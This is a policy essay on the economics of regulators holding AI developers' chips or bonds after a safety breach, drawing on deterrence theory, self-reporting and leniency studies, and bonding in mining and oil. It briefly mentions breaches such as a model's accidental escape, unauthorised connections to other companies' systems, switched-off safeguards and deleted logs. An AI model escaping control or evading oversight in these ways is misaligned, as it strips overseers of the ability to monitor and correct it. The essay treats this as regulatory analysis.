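An AI authority could choose a smaller consequence that it would be willing to impose, such as a return to the previous stage of release or the loss of part of a bond. It should also define the trigger precisely, which the letter ending the Fable 5 order did not do. Triggers could include an unauthorised connection to another company's systems or switching off a required safeguard without permission. A minor fault that the developer finds and promptly reports should lead to a review instead, or the developer would have a good reason to hide it. Concealing an incident deserves the heavier penalty, as ZTE lost its access because it was dishonest about its repairs.

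### Why AI is harder

The biggest difference is how quickly developers replace their models. The Fed took 131 days to answer Wells Fargo's second set of plans, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. A regulator working at the Fed's pace could spend months assessing a model that the developer had already replaced. A developer that released a new version every 75 days would release about 35 versions while Wells Fargo's cap lasted.

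When a developer keeps releasing new versions of its model, it is hard to decide what a period of good performance applies to. If the period restarts with every version, a restriction might never end. If it never restarts, the developer could get the restriction lifted with a safe model and then switch to a dangerous one. A reasonable compromise would be to base most of the criteria on things that outlast a model, such as the test environments, the monitoring and the way staff approve risky experiments. Each new version would inherit the earlier record if it passed a fixed set of tests within, say, two weeks and the developer had not weakened its safeguards.

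Regulators in the older industries also have better standards to check against. An FAA inspector can compare an aircraft with its approved design and see that four bolts are missing. There is no approved design for a language model's behaviour, so an AI authority's decisions would be easier to dispute.

The Fed, the FAA and the NRC already supervised these companies and had staff who knew them well. The FAA could put more inspectors in Boeing's factory, and Fed staff met Wells Fargo's managers every week. No American agency has similar continuing authority over AI developers. An agency would probably have to negotiate for access, which may be why the Fable 5 restriction ended with promises of cooperation.

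The long restrictions are also a poor guide to how long an authority should hold seized hardware. The caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing limited growth but let both companies keep lending and building aircraft. Even so, the cap cost Wells Fargo about $39 billion in missed profits by one measure, according to InvestmentNews. A developer without its chips might have no business left to run while it waited for a review. The closer a measure comes to stopping the developer's work, the faster the authority needs to be able to check the repair.

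## Does holding assets after the repair make developers safer?

Holding assets after the repair probably makes developers safer only if they can end the hold by behaving well. The threat of losing assets can deter developers from committing a breach, and the prospect of getting them back can encourage developers to repair one. A hold of fixed length can deter breaches but doesn't encourage repairs. Nobody has measured either effect on AI developers, so the argument rests on economic theory and evidence from other fields, such as policing, cartels and oil drilling.

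### What deters a breach

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money, so the number of offences depends on both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. A developer deciding how carefully to test a model can make a similar calculation.

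*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the theory, gives the standard formula for the best fine, which is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a breach does $100 million of damage and the authority detects 30% of such breaches, the fine should be about $333 million. The developer then pays an average of $100 million per breach, which equals the harm. The hypothetical developer's 10,000 idle chips have a rental value of $14.4 million a month, so a hold would have to last about 23 months to cost as much as the fine.

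Deterrence is still a good reason to penalise a developer after it has fixed the fault, but a poor reason to hold its chips. Becker points out that a fine causes society almost no net loss, since somebody else receives the money, whereas society usually loses more from prison than the prisoner does. Holding chips idle is more like prison, because the developer loses the use of them and nobody else gains it. An authority should prefer a fine if the law allows a large enough one, but California's law doesn't.

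Holding assets can also prevent harm directly, by taking away the means of causing it. Polinsky and Shavell call this *incapacitation* and say it should continue only while the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a relapse would do $1 billion of damage and holding the chips would certainly prevent it. Another month's hold, at a cost of $14.4 million, is worthwhile only if the chance of a relapse in that month is above 1.44%. For a relapse that would do $100 million of damage, the chance would have to be above 14.4%, and an authority that thought the risk was that high is unlikely to have accepted the repair. The case for a hold is weaker still if the developer can rent other chips.

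### Developers that cannot pay for the harm

Large penalties work badly on companies that can't pay them. In Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If a company spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and the accident does harm *L*, society wants it to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

But a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is indifferent to risk, it therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and spends too little.

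Suppose a $60 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $2 billion to lose would save just $20 million in expected losses, so it would not buy it.

Keeping that developer's chips after a repair doesn't solve this problem, because the chips are already among the assets it could lose. Keeping them may also hurt victims, because the chips lose value while the authority holds them, which leaves less money to compensate them.

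A clear safety standard works better on companies too poor to pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell shows that some of them will still take proper care if doing so frees them from liability entirely. Precise release criteria could have a similar effect, because a developer that meets them avoids the rest of the hold.

He also considers compulsory liability insurance, which makes a company pay for expected harm through its premiums. Insurance improves safety if insurers can see how careful the company is, but it can reduce care if they can't. Since even specialist reviewers struggle to judge whether a model is safe, insurance alone looks unreliable for advanced AI.

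### Three ways to end a hold

A simple model shows how the release rule affects a developer's choices. Assume that the chips cost the developer $14.4 million for each month it is without them, that a repair costs $40 million and takes four months, and that the authority detects 30% of breaches. The repair cost and the detection rate are invented for illustration. Compare these rules:

- **Fixed hold.** The authority keeps the chips for 12 months whatever the developer does.
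- **Release on repair.** It returns them as soon as it has verified the repair, in month four.
- **Release after a proving period.** It returns them after three more months of good conduct, in month seven.

If the developer doesn't repair the fault, it loses the chips for 12 months under every rule. We assume for now that its only gain from the repair is getting the chips back sooner.

| | Fixed hold | Release on repair | Release after a proving period |
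|---|---|---|---|
| Lost computing | $172.8 million | $57.6 million | $100.8 million |
| Repair | None | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total cost if caught | $172.8 million | $97.6 million | $140.8 million |
| Expected cost of a breach (30% of the total) | $51.8 million | $29.3 million | $42.2 million |
| Computing saved by repairing | Nothing | $115.2 million | $72 million |

The developer makes the repair under either conditional rule because it saves more than its $40 million cost. Under the fixed hold, the developer would spend $40 million and get nothing back.

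The fixed hold deters breaches best. Suppose a $4 million safeguard would cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. It would then save the developer a tenth of the expected cost of a breach. That saving is $5.2 million under the fixed hold, $4.2 million with the proving period, and $2.9 million if the chips are released on repair. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard under the fixed hold or the proving period, but not under release on repair.

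A fine could remove most of this trade-off. If the authority released the chips in month four and fined the developer $75.2 million, the total cost would again be $172.8 million. The fine would deter breaches as much as the fixed hold does, the developer would still make the repair, and $115.2 million of computing would not go to waste. On these assumptions, a fixed hold makes sense only if the authority can't impose a large enough fine or the developer can't pay it.

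A proving period can also be too long to give the developer a reason to repair. If it must show five months of good conduct after the repair, the developer saves $43.2 million by repairing, which barely covers the cost. If it must show six, it saves only $28.8 million and would do better to wait for the year to end without repairing. An authority could avoid this by holding the chips for as long as the fault remains, but the outcome would then depend even more on its judgment of the repair.

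### Why three more months might be worth it

The table is based on the assumption that the authority can tell a good repair from a bad one. Polinsky and Shavell explain that mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions both weaken deterrence, because the first lower the expected penalty for an offence and the second reduce the benefit of obeying the law. Likewise, a developer has less reason to make a good repair if the authority might accept a bad one or reject a good one.

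Suppose the authority accepts 90% of genuine repairs, but also 60% of superficial fixes that cost the developer nothing. Under release on repair, a genuine repair then raises the developer's chance of getting its chips back in month four by only 30 percentage points. That increase is worth 30% of $115.2 million, or $34.6 million, which is less than the genuine repair costs, so the superficial fix is more profitable.

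If three more months of observation cut the acceptance rate for superficial fixes to 20%, the gap between that rate and the rate for genuine repairs becomes 70 points. Release in month seven saves less, $72 million, but 70% of that is $50.4 million, enough to make the genuine repair worthwhile. This is the best economic argument for holding assets after a repair. It depends on the extra months producing real evidence, and they may not if the developer has no chips to run the repaired model on.

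The model doesn't account for customer pressure, which would lead most developers to repair a serious fault anyway. It also leaves out whether the developer can find other chips, which affects the true monthly cost of the hold. And it treats the 30% chance of detection as fixed, although a developer can lower it by keeping quiet.

### Will developers hide their incidents?

A developer that discovers its own breach must decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows that an offender indifferent to risk will report only if the penalty for reporting is no larger than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught. If a developer that doesn't report has a 30% chance of being caught and would then lose its chips for 12 months, one that reports should lose them for no more than 3.6 months, even before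 counting the cost of a repair.

Having to pay for the repair gives a developer more reason to hide a breach. Suppose the authority takes no chips from developers that report, but requires them to spend the $40 million on the repair. A developer that hides the breach leaves the fault in place and faces the expected cost in the table. Under release on repair, that cost is $29.3 million, so the developer stays silent. The proving period raises it to $42.2 million, slightly more than the cost of reporting, so the developer reports.

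It would therefore make sense to reserve the longer hold for developers that conceal a breach, and let those that report one keep their chips while they make repairs. Reporting can also limit the damage, as Kaplow and Shavell note about toxic spills. The reward for reporting should be smaller if the authority already has strong evidence.

The authority should also save its heaviest penalties for the worst offences. Polinsky and Shavell use the term *marginal deterrence* for discouraging a worse offence by punishing it more than a lesser one. A developer that already faces the maximum hold for an accidental escape has little more to lose by deleting the logs.

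Studies of leniency suggest that companies respond to such incentives. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of US cartel prosecutions, before and after 1993, when the Justice Department began offering more generous leniency to companies that confessed. It estimated that leniency reduced the formation of cartels by 59% and raised their detection rate by 62%. These estimates come from fitting a model of cartel behaviour, because nobody can count undetected cartels.

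An AI authority shouldn't expect effects that large. Members of a cartel race to confess because any of them can betray the others, but a developer that conceals an accident may have no partner who could report it. Its employees still could, so protecting whistleblowers might give it some of the same incentive to confess.

Environmental regulation is a closer comparison. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American industrial facilities that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations. Regulators inspected these facilities less afterwards, yet the facilities' compliance and environmental performance improved. Facilities that choose to disclose may be better run to begin with, so leniency may not explain all of the improvement, but the results are some evidence that it need not make companies careless.

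Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some offenders don't report themselves even when doing so would reduce their penalty. The reduction may be too small, they may underestimate the penalty, they may not know they have broken a rule, or they may know they are especially unlikely to be caught. The last reason is worrying for AI because a developer often controls the only logs of what its model did.

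### Bonds and hostages

An asset can also secure a promise about the future. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) discusses the use of "hostages" to support exchange. A hostage here is anything valuable that a party will lose if it breaks its word. It makes cheating less profitable, can compensate the other side, and may show that the party expects to behave well. Williamson distinguishes commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

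If an authority keeps a developer's chips without setting conditions for their return, the chips are closer to a threat than to security for a promise. To make them security, the authority would have to make a commitment too, for example by agreeing to pay rent if it kept the chips past a set date.

Holding a developer's money works better than holding its hardware. Suppose the authority returns the chips in month four and takes a $43.2 million bond for the three-month proving period. The developer forfeits the bond if it breaks its promises. At 10% annual interest, tying up the money costs the developer about $1.1 million, while losing the chips for those three months would cost it $43.2 million. The developer has as much to lose by misbehaving, and the authority can observe the repaired model in use. The lower cost would also weaken deterrence before a breach, which is another reason to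 fine the developer for the breach itself.

The lignite-industry guide *6m. Step Seven* describes how a mining company must restore the land it has mined and then wait through 10 years of monitoring before the state releases its bond. The company remains liable for environmental problems during that time. Ten years is far too long for an AI model, but the same idea could apply with a shorter monitoring period after a repair.

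A bond is most useful when a company might disappear. Davis (2015) points out that by the time anyone understands the damage a natural gas producer did, the producer may no longer exist or may have too little money to pay for it. In Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley's (2020) theoretical model of a mine, a bond stops the company from producing too much waste if it can go bankrupt, but doesn't change its behaviour if it can't. So a bond might change a heavily indebted start-up's incentives a lot and Google's only a little.

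Good evidence that holding assets improves safety comes from Texas, which began requiring bonds from oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that about 6% of producers left the industry, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and that environmental outcomes improved sharply. Texas required the bonds before any particular breach, so the study is stronger evidence for a general bond than for one imposed after a repair.

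Bonds have drawbacks too. Shogren and Herriges list moral hazard, shortages of cash and legal restrictions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that financial requirements can shut out companies with few assets. In AI, that might leave the market to the largest developers. Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may set a mining bond below the full cost of restoring the land.

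### What officials gain by holding on

Officials may keep an asset to win concessions unrelated to safety, much as President Trump linked ZTE's export ban to trade talks. That motive is hard to rule out in the Fable 5 case because the undertakings were not disclosed. Using assets this way would be unfair and would weaken deterrence. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, when enforcers extort money from innocent people, obeying the law has less advantage over breaking it. Similarly, a developer has less reason to pay for a repair if it expects to lose its chips for political reasons however good the repair is.

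The best evidence on revenue comes from American police forces, many of which can keep some of what they seize. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) compared police seizures with local budgets and found that local governments cut other police funding when seizures rose, and that police responded to how much they kept after those cuts. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) compared places with different budget deficits and rules on keeping forfeited property. Where police could keep the revenue more easily, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose with local deficits, but those of white people did not.

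Kelly (2019), in *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue?*, found that a one-point rise in local unemployment went with a roughly 9% increase in seizures, while extra forfeiture money did little to help police solve crimes. The study's publisher, the Institute for Justice, campaigns against civil forfeiture and represented the owner of the Land Rover in *Timbs*, but the study's result is consistent with the other two.

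These studies are good evidence that money influences what enforcers do, but weaker evidence of how an AI authority would behave. Police make thousands of small seizures from people who often can't afford to contest them, while a leading developer has excellent lawyers. But an AI authority's incentive to seize could also be stronger, because the sums would be much larger and a government short of computing power might want the chips. The simplest protection is to send any fines or forfeited bonds to victims or the general treasury, and to let someone outside the agency decide whether the developer has met the release criteria.

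### Rivals and customers

A hold may also move work to a less careful developer. If 80% of the work moves to a rival whose models cause twice as many incidents per task, and the other 20% isn't done, the number of incidents rises by 60%. This objection is weak before the repair, when the first developer's model may be the more dangerous one. It gets stronger afterwards, especially if the rival is abroad and the authority can't apply the same rules to it. The objection is partly answered if the rival is domestic, because seeing a competitor lose its chips might make it more careful if it believes the same could happen to it.

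Holding a developer's compute or model weights also cuts off its customers, who did nothing wrong. Some use the models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, so losing access could make other companies easier to attack. An authority holding chips could keep some running for defensive work, much as approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 early.

However, exemptions reduce the pressure on the developer. If half the chips kept earning money, the hold would cost the developer $7.2 million a month. Releasing the chips after the proving period would save it $36 million, less than the $40 million repair, while releasing them as soon as the repair is done would save $57.6 million and still make the repair worthwhile. An authority that exempts many users therefore has to shorten the proving period or find another penalty.
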